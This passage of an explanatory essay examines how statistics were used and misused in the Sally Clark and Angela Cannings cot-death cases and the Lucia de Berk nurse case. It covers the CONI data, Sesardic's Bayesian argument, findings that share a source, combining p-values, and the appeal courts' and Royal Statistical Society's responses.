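The CONI families resemble the Clarks in that doctors had not attributed the first baby's death to violence. But many CONI families were poorer or smoked, so a ratio of 9 may be too favourable to a family with none of the known risk factors.

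A 1998 report on the programme's first 5,000 babies had classed a larger share of unexpected deaths as unnatural. According to the Folbigg Inquiry's *Counsel assisting Part 2 Chapter 6*, 44 of the babies died, 35 of them unexpectedly, and the researchers finally classed only eight as true cot deaths. In *Was message of sudden infant death study misleading?*, an investigation for the BMJ, Gornall (2006) pointed out that the report had called at least 14 of the 35 unexpected deaths unnatural. That is 40 percent, compared with 15 percent in the Lancet paper, which found 7 probable homicides among 48 unexpected deaths. Gornall also objected that the team had counted as natural all 13 deaths for which it lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion. By then, lawyers had relied on the Lancet paper in several murder appeals.

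Carpenter, Waite and colleagues (2007), in *Special report adds nothing new, say paper authors*, explained the difference. The 14 had included four babies who died in bed with their parents. The researchers first called these deaths "non-natural" because they were possibly accidental, but later moved them to SIDS, following the practice of the CESDI study. The 14 had also included cases with an open verdict, meaning a coroner could not settle the cause. The team said it had not reclassified any death previously attributed to homicide or deliberate injury. Of the 13 disputed deaths, eight had certificates giving SIDS as the cause, and none had been attributed to homicide.

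The change to the bed-sharing deaths is reasonable for a murder trial. A parent who accidentally smothers a baby while asleep has not murdered it, so "unnatural" was a poor substitute for "murder". The treatment of the open verdicts is harder to defend, because a coroner who cannot decide has given no reason to classify the death either way.

In *Repeat sudden unexpected infant deaths/Authors' reply*, their answer to critics in the Lancet, Carpenter's team acknowledged that the 13 incomplete cases made up 28 percent of the total. Without them, there are 27 natural deaths and 6 homicides, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Nobody proposed counting all 13 as homicides, but doing so would still leave 27 natural deaths and 19 homicides.

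Bacon and Hey were referring to this study when they objected to calling unexplained deaths natural, and their objection also applies to the 27. Pathologists often cannot distinguish SIDS from smothering with something soft, so even a complete investigation may not establish the cause of death. The figure of 6.7 is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval accounts for chance but assumes every diagnosis is correct. Still, homicide would be the more common cause only if at least 18 of the 40 "natural" deaths were hidden homicides.

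Doctors and lawyers had been using a cruder rule, known as Meadow's law, by which one sudden infant death is a tragedy, two are suspicious and three are murder. An editor's note to Hill's paper attributes the idea to two American pathologists, D.J. and V.J.M. Di Maio, who stated it as an opinion without supporting data. But they also wrote that a mother should have the benefit of the doubt after a second death.

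### Sesardic's case against the statisticians

Sesardic accepted that a court should compare two natural deaths with two murders. He argued that the statisticians had then got every part of the comparison wrong, and that correcting their mistakes made Clark look almost certainly guilty. He split the comparison into three ratios:

odds of two SIDS deaths against two murders = (chance of a first SIDS death ÷ chance of a first murder) × (chance of a second SIDS death after a first ÷ chance of a second murder after a first) × (probability of the other evidence given two SIDS deaths ÷ its probability given two murders)

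For a single death, he disputed figures that Dawid had published in a 2002 book chapter. Dawid had compared the SIDS rate of 1 in 8,543 with 7 infant murders among 642,093 births in 1997, which made SIDS about 11 times as likely as murder. But the official statistics for that year listed another 17 babies who died from injuries that might or might not have been deliberate, and the statistics office advised adding these to get a better estimate of homicides. Police recorded 33 homicides that year and an average of 30 a year. Dawid had also compared the SIDS rate for low-risk families with the murder rate for all families.

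Sesardic then allowed for murders that doctors had recorded as SIDS. Because SIDS is so much more common than recorded homicide, a few such mistakes change the homicide rate drastically. His figures for the whole population are:

| Share of recorded SIDS deaths that were really homicides | SIDS deaths for each homicide |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4 |
| 5% | 8.6 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 15% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.1 |

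He used the figure of 10 percent from a 2004 review of the evidence, which gave a ratio of 5.6. Some murders do go undetected. In 1972 an American doctor, Alfred Steinschneider, published a paper about the Hoyt family in New York State, who had lost five young children. He suggested that an inherited breathing disorder had killed them, and many doctors took the paper as evidence that SIDS runs in families. A forensic pathologist who read it years later suspected murder, and in 1995 a jury convicted the mother, Waneta Hoyt, of killing all five. She had confessed but later withdrew the confession.

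For the second death, Sesardic objected to Dawid's squaring of the murder rate. He argued that this was a worse error than squaring the SIDS rate, because recording Christopher's death as SIDS endangered the next baby only if Christopher's mother had killed him. He used Joyce's figure of 1 in 10 for the chance of a second murder. For a second SIDS death, he assumed independence and used a risk of 0.00069. Dividing the SIDS risk by the chance of murder gives 0.0069.

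Multiplying 5.6 by 0.0069 gives about 0.04, which makes double murder 25 times as likely as double SIDS before any medical evidence is considered. For that evidence, Sesardic used Dawid's likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds of double murder to 125 to 1, a probability above 99 percent. Dawid's published figures had given a probability of 4 percent, and Joyce's 33 percent. Sesardic repeated the calculation with a fourfold increase in SIDS risk after a first death, and with each share of hidden homicides in the table, and the probability of double murder never fell below 90 percent.

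### Testing the 99 percent

Sesardic was right that Dawid's count of seven was much too low, and that squaring a murder rate is the wrong way to estimate how often parents kill twice. Dawid had warned against using the squared figure as an estimate in his statement for Clark's appeal, but his 2002 calculation relied on a squared rate.

The assumption that SIDS deaths are independent has fared worse. Kevin Korb, who writes on Bayesian reasoning, objected that the studies finding no raised risk to later babies control for risk factors that siblings share, such as alcohol and sleeping practices. A court needs to know how much a first death raises the risk of a second through any cause that Meadow had not already allowed for. This objection does not undermine every study Sesardic cites, since one from Washington State adjusted only for family size and the mother's age. But the later research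 in Britain and Denmark found risks to later babies several times the average.

The weakest number is the 1 in 10 for a second murder. Joyce had said that this figure almost certainly overestimated the chance of double murder, and Hill's figure was 13 times lower. None of the statisticians had combined a 1 in 10 chance of a second murder with independence for SIDS, although Sesardic presented his answer as following from their own premises. Joyce had combined the 1 in 10 with a 1 in 100 risk of SIDS for a second baby.

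The CONI records allow a check that he did not make. According to Bacon and Hey, the study covered 5,229 families that had each lost a baby to an apparently unexplained death. If 10 percent of those deaths were murders, about 523 families included a parent who had killed. If each of these parents then had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the next baby, there should have been about 52 more murders, or about 26 if only 5 percent of the first deaths were murders. There were 48 unexpected deaths of all kinds in the programme, and its investigators judged seven of them to be probable homicides.

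Clark joined CONI, so the families who joined are the right comparison for her. Sesardic might object, as he did to Hill's figure, that CONI was voluntary and that parents with something to hide would stay away. That could well be true of the population at large without changing the comparison for Clark. The investigators may also have missed some murders, but they would have had to miss more than six in every seven to reconcile their count with 52.

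If all seven homicides followed an earlier murder, the chance of a second murder would be 7 in 523, or about 1.3 percent. The next table shows the results of using this percentage and Hill's figure in Sesardic's formula. The fourfold increase is Sesardic's own upper limit for SIDS, and the last column applies the likelihood ratio of 5.

| Hidden homicides among SIDS deaths | SIDS risk after a first death | Chance of a second murder | Odds before medical evidence | Probability of double murder after it |
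|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unchanged | 10% | 26 to 1 for murder | 99% |
| 10% | Four times | 10% | 6.5 to 1 for murder | 97% |
| 10% | Four times | 1.3% | 1.2 to 1 for SIDS | 81% |
| 10% | Four times | 0.78% | 2 to 1 for SIDS | 72% |
| 0% | Four times | 0.78% | 6.5 to 1 for SIDS | 44% |

Sesardic's 25 to 1 differs from the 26 in the top row only because he rounded. The bottom row is too generous to the defence, since some recorded SIDS deaths are surely homicides. Every row also uses the SIDS rate for the whole population. Using the rate for families like the Clarks, and reducing the homicide rate in proportion, would move the odds towards murder by a factor of about six and a half, unless a hidden cause offset this. So neither 99 percent nor the 4 percent from Dawid's published figures has a good basis.

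Because the prior odds are so uncertain, much depends on the medical evidence. Joyce had reduced it to the fact that both children were dead, which is certain under either explanation and so gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Sesardic rightly called this a misrepresentation of the trial. He listed evidence from the 2000 appeal judgment, including a rib fracture about four weeks old, fresh bleeding around the spine and Clark's inconsistent accounts of where one of the babies had died. He thought Dawid's ratio of 5 was too low for this evidence, but Dawid had invented that figure, and the doctors disagreed about many of the findings.

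Sesardic considered only what the court knew in 2000, because the statisticians had written before the second appeal. He therefore left out the bacterium found in the fluid around Harry's brain and spinal cord, which any estimate of whether Clark was guilty would have to include. If such a result were five times as probable in a natural death as in a murder, and independent of the other findings given the cause of death, it would completely cancel Dawid's likelihood ratio.

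## Combining findings that share a source

Besides the statistic, the prosecution at Clark's trial relied on seven similarities between the deaths and a long list of medical findings. Treating these findings as independent exaggerates the strength of the evidence if they share a source, just as squaring the probability of one death exaggerates the rarity of two deaths that share a cause.

### The seven similarities

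In 2003 the Court of Appeal kept only the last two items on the prosecution's list, provided the jury accepted the medical evidence behind them.

| Similarity | The court's response |
|---|---|
| The boys died at about the same age, 11 weeks and 8 weeks | Babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks |
| Clark found both unconscious in the bedroom, allegedly in a bouncy chair | Not a significant sign of murder |
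| She found both at about 9:30 pm, soon after a successful feed | Harry had vomited, and his post mortem showed no evidence of a recent meal |
| She was alone with each boy when she found him | Mothers often look after young babies alone |
| Her husband was away, or about to go away, for work | Ordinary family life will always supply some loose similarity like this |
| Each body showed signs consistent with earlier abuse | Relevant, if the jury accepted the evidence |
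| Each body showed signs consistent with recent deliberate injury | Relevant, if the jury accepted the evidence |

The first five would be common after murders and natural deaths alike, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Some of them also overlap, as beards and moustaches did in Collins. If the father is out, the mother is alone with the baby, and so she is the one who finds it lifeless.

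The prosecution also counted matches and left out differences. Stephen Clark was at a party when Christopher died but at home when Harry did, and the list described him on both evenings as "away or about to go away". Williams, the pathologist, thought someone had smothered Christopher but shaken Harry.

Meadow used the pair of deaths to strengthen his medical opinion. According to The Irish Times' *Expert told court multiple cot deaths 'one in 73m'*, he said that the unnatural character of each death was "enhanced by the fact that two deaths have occurred at about the same age". Prosecuting counsel also asked him whether the deaths had suspicious features in addition to the 1 in 73 million chance, and he agreed that they did. A juror could therefore count the rarity of two deaths twice, once as a number and again as part of a medical opinion.

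### The reliance on one pathologist

Nobody had noticed a suspicious injury on either boy while he was alive, so the case depended on the medical evidence. Williams carried out the only post mortem on Christopher and the first one on Harry. The Court of Appeal concluded that the jury could not have convicted on either count unless it was sure it could rely on Williams.

In Christopher's case, the prosecution pointed to small bruises, a split in the frenulum (the fold of tissue between the upper lip and the gum) and blood in the lungs. Hospital staff had not seen the bruises, and Williams had not cut into them to confirm what they were. His photographs of the frenulum were too poor for anyone else to assess the split. The lung slides survived, so other doctors could check them, and the prosecution's experts agreed that they showed both fresh and old bleeding. However, Christopher had had a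 nosebleed about ten days before he died, while he was in his father's care.

Some of Williams's findings on Harry were undermined before the verdict. He reported tears in the brain, but the prosecution's own neuropathologist saw none that had clearly occurred before death. He also reported bleeding in the retinas. Professor Green, another prosecution expert, considered this significant until a defence specialist persuaded him, shortly before the trial, that an error in preparing the slides had created the appearance of bleeding. Until then the two experts had agreed about the retinas, but both had relied on the same faulty slides, so the second opinion added very little.

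Other findings had better support. One prosecution expert confirmed from a slide that new bone had grown on one of Harry's ribs, and the neuropathologist agreed with Williams about fresh bleeding around the spine. Such checks made these findings less dependent on Williams's judgment, but they still depended on how he had taken and prepared the samples.

The findings on Christopher also depended on those on Harry. After examining Harry, Williams changed his mind about Christopher and stopped blaming the split frenulum on the attempts at resuscitation. He had some good reasons, including new research that linked traces of old blood in the lungs with asphyxia, but by then he already believed that someone had shaken Harry.

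Knowing the background to a death can change a pathologist's diagnosis. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged the same autopsy findings with different background details. They were more likely to call the death a homicide when told that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when told that the child was white and with a grandmother. Some specialists replied that the carer's identity is relevant. Even if it is, a jury should not treat the diagnosis as independent of the carer's identity. If suspicion about Harry's death influenced the diagnosis for Christopher, a juror who used Christopher's death to confirm that Harry was murdered would count the same suspicion twice.

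Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding facts from some of the people in an investigation when those facts could bias them. The Court of Appeal had rejected a similar idea in Clark's case, because a post mortem alters the body and a pathologist needs to know beforehand which explanations to test. That is a good reason to brief the first pathologist fully, but it doesn't apply to stored slides. Someone who knew nothing about Harry could have examined Christopher's slides.

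### Two counts and one figure

The jury had to reach a separate verdict on each death. The evidence about Christopher's death was weak on its own. Williams described smothering as a possibility "in a broad range", and two of the other three prosecution experts would have recorded the cause of death as unascertained. The Court of Appeal doubted that any jury could have been sure of murder from this evidence alone, and thought the evidence about Harry may have decided the verdict.

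A parent who has killed one baby is far more likely than other parents to have killed another, so it can be legitimate to reason from one death to the other. But if the conviction for Christopher's death depends on the finding that Clark killed Harry, it cannot also support that finding. It must also be overturned if the evidence about Harry proves unreliable, as happened after the undisclosed laboratory results came to light.

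The court also complained that the figure of 1 in 73 million encouraged the jury to consider the two counts "together as a package". The figure was for two SIDS deaths, so it became irrelevant once a juror decided that one of the deaths was not SIDS. In that case, the court said, the chance that the other death was SIDS would be 1 in 8,543. This was itself a mistake, because the jury needed the chance that a baby who had already died suddenly had died of SIDS, which is much higher.

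### The likelihood ratio of two findings

The rule for combining two findings resembles the rule for the probability of two deaths:

likelihood ratio of both findings = likelihood ratio of the first × likelihood ratio of the second given the first

The last term compares the probability of the second finding under murder with its probability under natural death, given the first finding. It equals the second finding's ordinary likelihood ratio if the two findings are conditionally independent given the cause of death, and multiplying the separate ratios is safe only in that case.

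A shared observer can break this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pathologist looks for two signs of murder. With probability 0.1, something goes wrong, such as a contaminated sample or a fixed belief in the suspect's guilt, and the pathologist reports both signs whether or not the death was murder. Otherwise, the pathologist reports each sign independently, with probability 0.5 if the death was murder and 0.05 if it was natural.

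The chance that the pathologist reports the first sign is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 after a murder and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 after a natural death. The chance that the pathologist reports both signs is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.325 after a murder and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.102 after a natural death.

| Report | Chance if murder | Chance if natural | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 0.55 | 0.145 | 3.8 |
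| Second sign, given the first | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Both signs | 0.325 | 0.102 | 3.2 |

Multiplying 3.8 by itself gives 14.4, but the true ratio for both signs is only 3.2, less than the 3.8 for one sign alone. With the prior odds of 1 to 3 from Dawid's illustration, multiplication gives a probability of murder of 83 percent instead of the correct 51 percent.

The second sign weakens the case for murder because natural deaths very rarely show both signs, so if the death was natural and the pathologist reports both, there is a 98 percent chance that the report is faulty. A report that the first sign was present and the second absent would be stronger evidence of murder, with a ratio of 5.3, because the fault cannot produce that report.

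With more signs from the same pathologist, multiplication would overstate the evidence even more. If the fault produced every sign at once, five signs out of five would have a true ratio of about 1.3, but multiplication would give 785. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in legal evidence, archaeology and cryptography. It concludes that once a systemic failure is possible, confidence in a hypothesis can fall as the evidence for it appears to grow. The ratio of 14.4 for two signs would be correct if a different pathologist examined separate samples for the second sign and the two pathologists made their mistakes independently.

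Nobody has measured how often Williams made errors that affected several findings at once, so we cannot use the example to calculate a likelihood ratio for the Clark evidence. But because one error could affect several findings, it is hard to assess Dawid's likelihood ratio of 5 by counting the findings on Sesardic's list.

### Lucia de Berk and the product of p-values

A Dutch court relied on a faulty multiplication and findings that shared a source when it convicted Lucia de Berk, a nurse in The Hague. She came under suspicion in 2001, after a child in her care died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital. In 2003 she received a life sentence for four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempts.

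Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the court consulted as a statistician, looked at "incidents", meaning emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation. For each of three wards he calculated a p-value, here the probability that a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would be present at as many incidents as she was, or more, if incidents fell on shifts at random. The shift counts come from *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010), and the p-values for the two Red Cross Hospital wards are calculated from them.

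| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| Incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| p-value | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

The first p-value had raised the suspicion, so Elffers multiplied it by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, to allow for the possibility of another nurse standing out instead. This gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three results together and got 1 in 342 million.

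Meester, Collins and colleagues, two of whom had testified for the defence, explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2008) why the product of p-values from different wards is not itself a p-value. A nurse who worked on 100 wards, with an ordinary record on each, would have a p-value of about a half for every ward. The product would be about 1 in 10^30, although nothing unusual had happened. Multiplying the p-values therefore makes a nurse look more suspicious simply for having worked on more wards.

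The fault here is not a lack of independence. If the wards are independent, the product correctly gives the chance of matching de Berk's record on every ward at once. But a p-value for the whole record has to count every result that is at least as extreme overall, including those where a nurse has more incidents on one ward and fewer on another. The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard correction. For three independent p-values with product q, the combined p-value is:

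q × (1 + L + L²/2), where L is the natural logarithm of 1/q

When q is 1 in 342 million, L is 19.65 and the bracket is about 214, so the combined p-value is about 1 in 1.6 million. Correcting only the multiplication would still have left a number that sounded damning. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, state that Fisher's method would have given 1 in 1,000 on Elffers's own data and assumptions, but the formula does not give that figure.

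### Differences between nurses and between shifts

Elffers's assumption that every nurse and every shift has the same risk of an incident makes a much bigger difference. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong pooled the wards, which gave 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, 14 of them in de Berk's 201 shifts. Under Elffers's assumptions, the chance of 14 or more in her shifts is 1 in 3.8 million. They then allowed each nurse a different rate of incidents, because nurses decide when to call a doctor and differ in experience and confidence.

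An average nurse would have 201 × 27/1,734 = 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts. If nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare, the chance of at least 14 is:

(3.13 ÷ 4.13)^14 = 0.0206, or about 1 in 49

Differences between nurses make long runs of incidents more common, just as differences between families make double deaths more common. The exponential distribution is a guess, however. The paper calls the variation it assumes "modest", but under this distribution, one of two randomly chosen nurses will have at least ten times the other's incident rate 18 percent of the time. The fourth and fifth rows below show further calculations, the fifth using a gamma distribution, a more flexible family that includes the exponential.

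| Method | Chance of a record like de Berk's |
|---|---|
| Product of three p-values (Elffers) | 1 in 342 million |
| Wards pooled, total number of incidents fixed | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Wards pooled, total not fixed, all nurses alike | 1 in 183,000 |
| Nurses' rates vary, with a standard deviation half the average | 1 in 720 |
| Nurses' rates vary exponentially | 1 in 49 |

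So the result depends mostly on how much nurses differ, which nobody had measured. In another approach, Meester and colleagues discarded the Juliana data because those data had prompted the suspicion. Using only the Red Cross wards, and correcting the number of de Berk's shifts on ward 41 from one to three, they got a probability of 0.022, or about 1 in 45.

Shifts differ as well, because deaths are more common at some times of day and nurses work in patterns, such as several night shifts in a row. One very ill patient can cause several incidents. The Juliana hospital also changed its policy on whether dying children should stay in hospital or go home, which could alter the number of incidents on a ward. A nurse who happened to work the harder shifts would see more incidents without causing any. Elffers told the court that his figure did not prove murder and that de Berk might have had harder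 shifts than her colleagues, but the judges rejected that explanation.

### How suspicion shaped the evidence

The counts of incidents were also unreliable. Hospital staff compiled them partly from memory, knowing who the suspect was, and without a formal definition of an incident. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report that one incident attributed to de Berk was no longer classed as an incident once it turned out to have happened during her holiday. Richard Gill, one of the three, had campaigned for her case to be reopened. If staff had overlooked one incident outside her shifts at the Juliana, the p-value there would rise from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million. If they had overlooked four, it would be 1 in 30,000. The hospital's director also failed to tell investigators that the same ward, under another name, had had even more incidents two years earlier.

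The appeal court said in 2004 that its verdict rested on medical evidence and that statistical calculations played no part in it. But some of the medical experts had classed incidents as suspicious because de Berk was there. Their opinions therefore depended on the shift data, and a judge who used them to confirm the pattern in those data would be counting the same evidence twice.

The court also relied on a chain of reasoning similar to the one that linked Christopher's death to Harry's. It treated one or two murders as proven by medical evidence, including signs of poisoning, and then accepted weaker evidence for the others because the number of incidents during one nurse's shifts seemed too high to be chance.

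The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to use Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence. As Meester and colleagues recount, he started with prior odds of 1 in 100,000 and multiplied them by four likelihood ratios: 1/2 because de Berk never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients, 7,000 for the 14 incidents, and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion". This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90 percent probability of guilt. De Vos meant to show that this was too low for a conviction. But his ratios were guesses, and he assumed that the four pieces of evidence were independent. Without the toxicology, the same calculation gives 15 percent.

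The toxicology evidence did fail. Skipr's *chronologisch overzicht zaak lucia de b*, a Dutch chronology of the case, records that in October 2007 a review commission recommended reopening it because scientists disagreed about whether one baby had been poisoned. By April 2008, further investigation had cast doubt on the poisoning and therefore on the whole conviction. The Supreme Court reopened the case that October, and in March 2010 the prosecutor asked for an acquittal. The appeal court in Arnhem acquitted de Berk in April 2010, after she had spent six years in prison. It ruled that there was no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010).

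## How the appeal courts and the Royal Statistical Society responded

In 2000 the Court of Appeal criticised how the figure of 1 in 73 million was used at trial but upheld the convictions. The Royal Statistical Society then publicly rejected the calculation. In 2003 the court said the jury should never have heard the figure in the way it did, though it quashed the convictions for a different reason.

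### The first appeal

Lord Justice Henry and two other judges heard the first appeal. According to the Court of Appeal's later judgment in *R v Clark* (2003), Clark's lawyers argued that the statistic was misleading, that the prosecution had ignored the court's existing guidance on DNA statistics, and that it had committed the prosecutor's fallacy in using the figure.

The judges rejected the first ground. They said Professor Berry had already told the jury why squaring was wrong. They also said the precise figure and "the number of noughts" separating low-risk from high-risk households did not matter, because the Crown was only making the broad point that repeated SIDS deaths are very unusual.

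That answer is inadequate because the rarity of two SIDS deaths matters only in comparison with the rarity of two murders, and the size of the figure affects that comparison. In Dawid's invented example, changing the chance of two SIDS deaths from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 73 million raised the probability of murder, before any medical evidence, from 25 to 83 percent.

The judges also rejected the second ground, which they treated as a complaint that Meadow had strayed outside his expertise. They thought he had based his conclusions on the medical and circumstantial evidence, not on statistics.

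The judges accepted part of the third point. They said that when a jury is deciding whether two deaths were natural, the figure of 1 in 73 million "is no help. It is merely a distraction." But they added that all that mattered for the jury was that a newborn has a very low risk of a true SIDS death, with "an even lower risk with a second child". If they meant the risk to a second baby after a first has died, the studies of later babies found the opposite. If they meant the risk of losing both, they were repeating that such deaths are rare, which helps a jury no more than the figure did.

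The judges considered the statistics "very much a side-show" because both sides agreed that neither death was a genuine case of SIDS. But if nobody was claiming two SIDS deaths, the chance of two SIDS deaths was irrelevant and the jury had no reason to hear it. The CCRC's summary, by contrast, describes the improbability of repeated SIDS as "central to the prosecution's case".

The court saw some substance in the criticism that the jury might have been distracted from the rest of the evidence, but thought that other evidence overwhelming. LCCSA's *R v Sally Clark* (2000), a one-sentence digest for London criminal lawyers, records that the trial judge had wrongly followed the Crown's approach to the rarity of double deaths and that the convictions were safe.

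The judges reached these conclusions without hearing a statistician. The defence had submitted written reports by Dawid and by Ian Evett of the Forensic Science Service, and asked to call both men. According to Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, Lord Justice Henry replied that their evidence "would only be argumentative" and that the subject was "hardly rocket science". In their judgment, the judges dismissed a comparison with the chance of two murders as "not realistic". Dawid complained that the court had given the written reports only cursory attention. He was not a neutral observer, but the remark about a second child suggests that the judges would have benefited from an explanation.

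Some of the public criticism of Meadow was also wrong. Stephen Watkins, who had criticised the conviction in the BMJ, suggested that a correct calculation might give a figure of only 1 in 8,500, according to The Lawyer's *The numbers game*. Dawid explains that Watkins wanted to disregard Christopher's death because it had drawn attention to Clark. Dawid objected that such a rule would make it impossible to convict anyone when the only evidence was what had led to the arrest. In any case, Harry's death, not Christopher's, had aroused suspicion.

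### The Royal Statistical Society's statement and letter

The Royal Statistical Society (2001) issued a public statement on 23 October, a year after the appeal failed. Three months later its president, Peter Green, made largely the same argument in a letter to the Lord Chancellor, the minister then responsible for the courts.

The Royal Statistical Society's first objection was that anyone who assumes independence has to justify it with data, and the prosecution had offered none. Without proposing a figure of its own, the Society showed that Meadow's had no support.

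The Royal Statistical Society also said in its statement that nobody could defend 1 in 73 million even as a "ballpark" figure, because the error was probably very large and in one direction. In his letter, Green applied this to the appeal judgment, in which the court had accepted the figure as showing "a very broad point, namely the rarity of double SIDS". He wrote that the error was almost certainly "against the defendant".

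Later research supports the Society on the direction of the error more clearly than on its size. If shared causes raise the risk equally in all kinds of family, squaring made two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks look two to four times rarer than they are. The error could be much larger if a few low-risk families have a strong hidden cause, but nobody knew in 2001 whether any did, and nobody has measured this since. The evidence therefore did not justify the Society's description of the error as "likely to be very large".

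The Society also criticised newspapers that had called 1 in 73 million the chance that the deaths were accidental. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, and it would have been an error even if the figure had been right. The Society said the jury had to weigh two explanations by comparing how likely the deaths were under each. It noted that the Court of Appeal had guidelines to prevent the fallacy with DNA evidence, and warned that other kinds of statistics carried the same danger.

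Green also criticised the appeal judges for repeating Meadow's claim that such a pair of deaths would happen by chance once in a hundred years. They had apparently not noticed that he had applied a rate for low-risk families to every birth in the country. The Royal Statistical Society was also concerned that the judges had been content with written submissions on the statistics.

### Would a statistician have prevented the error?

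Both documents urge that only "appropriately qualified statistical experts" present statistical evidence. The Society pointed out that nobody tolerates serious clinical errors by doctors, because they can kill patients, and that a statistical error in a murder trial can do comparable harm.

The demand is reasonable, but other cases show that a mathematical qualification isn't enough. The witness in *Collins* taught mathematics and explained the product rule correctly, but the prosecutor told him which numbers to assume. In *Sneed*, a professor of mathematics guessed how common a name was. At Clark's trial, the witness who objected to squaring the probability was Berry, a pathologist.

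Whether two cot deaths are independent is partly a medical question. A statistician can say what squaring the probability of one death assumes and what data would test that assumption, but needs doctors to explain which causes brothers might share. A statistician could have helped most at Clark's trial by asking for evidence of independence before the jury heard the squared figure. But the Society's proposal depends on lawyers and judges recognising when a calculation needs checking and asking for help. Clark's lawyers let Meadow present his calculation without objection, and at the first appeal the judges declined to hear two statisticians who were ready to testify. Green's letter offered to discuss the problem further and did not claim that it had a simple answer.

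### The 2003 court on the statistic

At the second appeal, the Court of Appeal regretted that nobody at the trial had considered whether the statistics were admissible or would give the jury any real help. It thought that if the defence had objected, the wisest course would have been to exclude them. Jurors already know that cot deaths are rare, and that two in a family are rarer still. Giving them the figure of 1 in 73 million, along with the claim that two such deaths in a family would happen about once a century, was "tantamount to saying" that they could be just about sure of murder without considering the rest of the evidence.

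The court was right about the effect of the figure but made mistakes in explaining why the figure was wrong. It wrote that the figure very probably "grossly overstates the chance" of two natural deaths, but it must have meant "understates".

The court also argued that if 1 in 73 million were correct, the CONI programme would be wasted effort, because the risk it guards against would be too small to matter. But CONI helps families that have already lost a baby, and 1 in 73 million is not the risk to their next one. Even if Meadow's assumptions were right, Harry's risk of SIDS after Christopher's death would have been 1 in 8,543, the same as for any other baby in a low-risk family. The court confused the chance of two deaths with the chance of a second death after a first, a distinction that Meadow's calculation had also obscured.

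These remarks do not bind later courts under English law because the court did not need them to quash the convictions. The court also made them after only brief argument, which further limits their authority. Dawid noted that the court accepted only in passing that the evidence had been misleading, without any new argument and with "frankly questionable" logic.

The court also left open whether jurors should hear the chance of two SIDS deaths compared with the chance of two murders, which would mean telling them how often mothers like the accused kill two babies. Dawid thought a court could properly make this comparison. Some legal scholars object that a court should judge a woman on what she did, not on how often similar women commit murder, and they conclude that juries should hear neither number. Their objection has force, because few people would want a jury to convict someone on the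 crime rate for her age and income. But jurors who hear neither number can still compare the two explanations, and they then have to rely on their own impressions of how common each one is.

### Angela Cannings and the review of other convictions

In *Cannings*, the same court considered what a jury may infer from repeated deaths when nobody gives a figure for their probability. Angela Cannings had four children. Gemma died in 1989 at 13 weeks, Jason in 1991 and Matthew in 1999. Jade stopped breathing at 11 weeks but recovered fully. In April 2002 a jury convicted Cannings of murdering the two boys. The prosecution alleged that she had smothered them and argued that the deaths and the other breathing crises formed a pattern.

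Dawid wrote that the main prosecution evidence against Cannings was again Meadow's testimony that such deaths were statistically improbable. In *R v Cannings* (2004), however, the Court of Appeal said that Meadow did not repeat the statistical evidence he had given about Clark. Cannings's barrister argued that he had implied it. The judges were more concerned with Meadow's standing. If Cannings's jury had known that such an eminent witness had made a serious mistake in Clark's case, it might have given his opinion less weight.

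The court quashed the convictions in December 2003 and gave its reasons the following month. It described two ways to approach three unexplained deaths in one family. One is to look for a known natural cause and, if there is none, to treat the rarity of such events as powerful evidence of deliberate harm. The other is to accept that the deaths are unexplained and may still be natural. The judges chose the second. Ruling out the natural causes currently known to doctors does not prove that someone harmed the children.

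The judges saw that starting from the idea that lightning does not strike three times can distort how a juror reads the rest of the evidence. The juror may take a mother's odd behaviour as a sign of guilt, but if the deaths were natural, almost any behaviour could be an expression of grief. One expert told the trial that it had become a "fashion" to assume that a further sudden death in a family must be a killing. The court replied that this "must now cease".

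The court agreed that three deaths were rare enough to demand a thorough investigation, and that the jury should consider all the evidence together, including the other deaths. It explained that proof of a natural cause for Matthew's death would have removed the suspicion it had cast on the earlier ones. The other deaths would have become much more suspicious, however, if it had been proved that Cannings deliberately harmed one child.

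The judges also cited research on CONI families that Carpenter's team had not yet published. In each of two families, two babies had died of the same inherited condition, a disorder of fat metabolism in one family and a heart rhythm disorder in the other. A third baby with the condition had helped doctors to diagnose or confirm it. The researchers wrote that a few years earlier these deaths would have been "totally unexplained" and at least one parent might have been suspected of murder. One of the babies had rib fractures, which doctors attributed to attempts at resuscitation.

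Near the end of the judgment, the court set out a rule for future cases. If reputable experts seriously disagree about the cause of two or more unexplained deaths in a family, and some of them think natural causes remain a reasonable possibility, prosecutors should not proceed without other strong evidence. In *R v Kai-Whitewind* (2005), the court clarified that this rule does not require a trial to stop whenever experts disagree.

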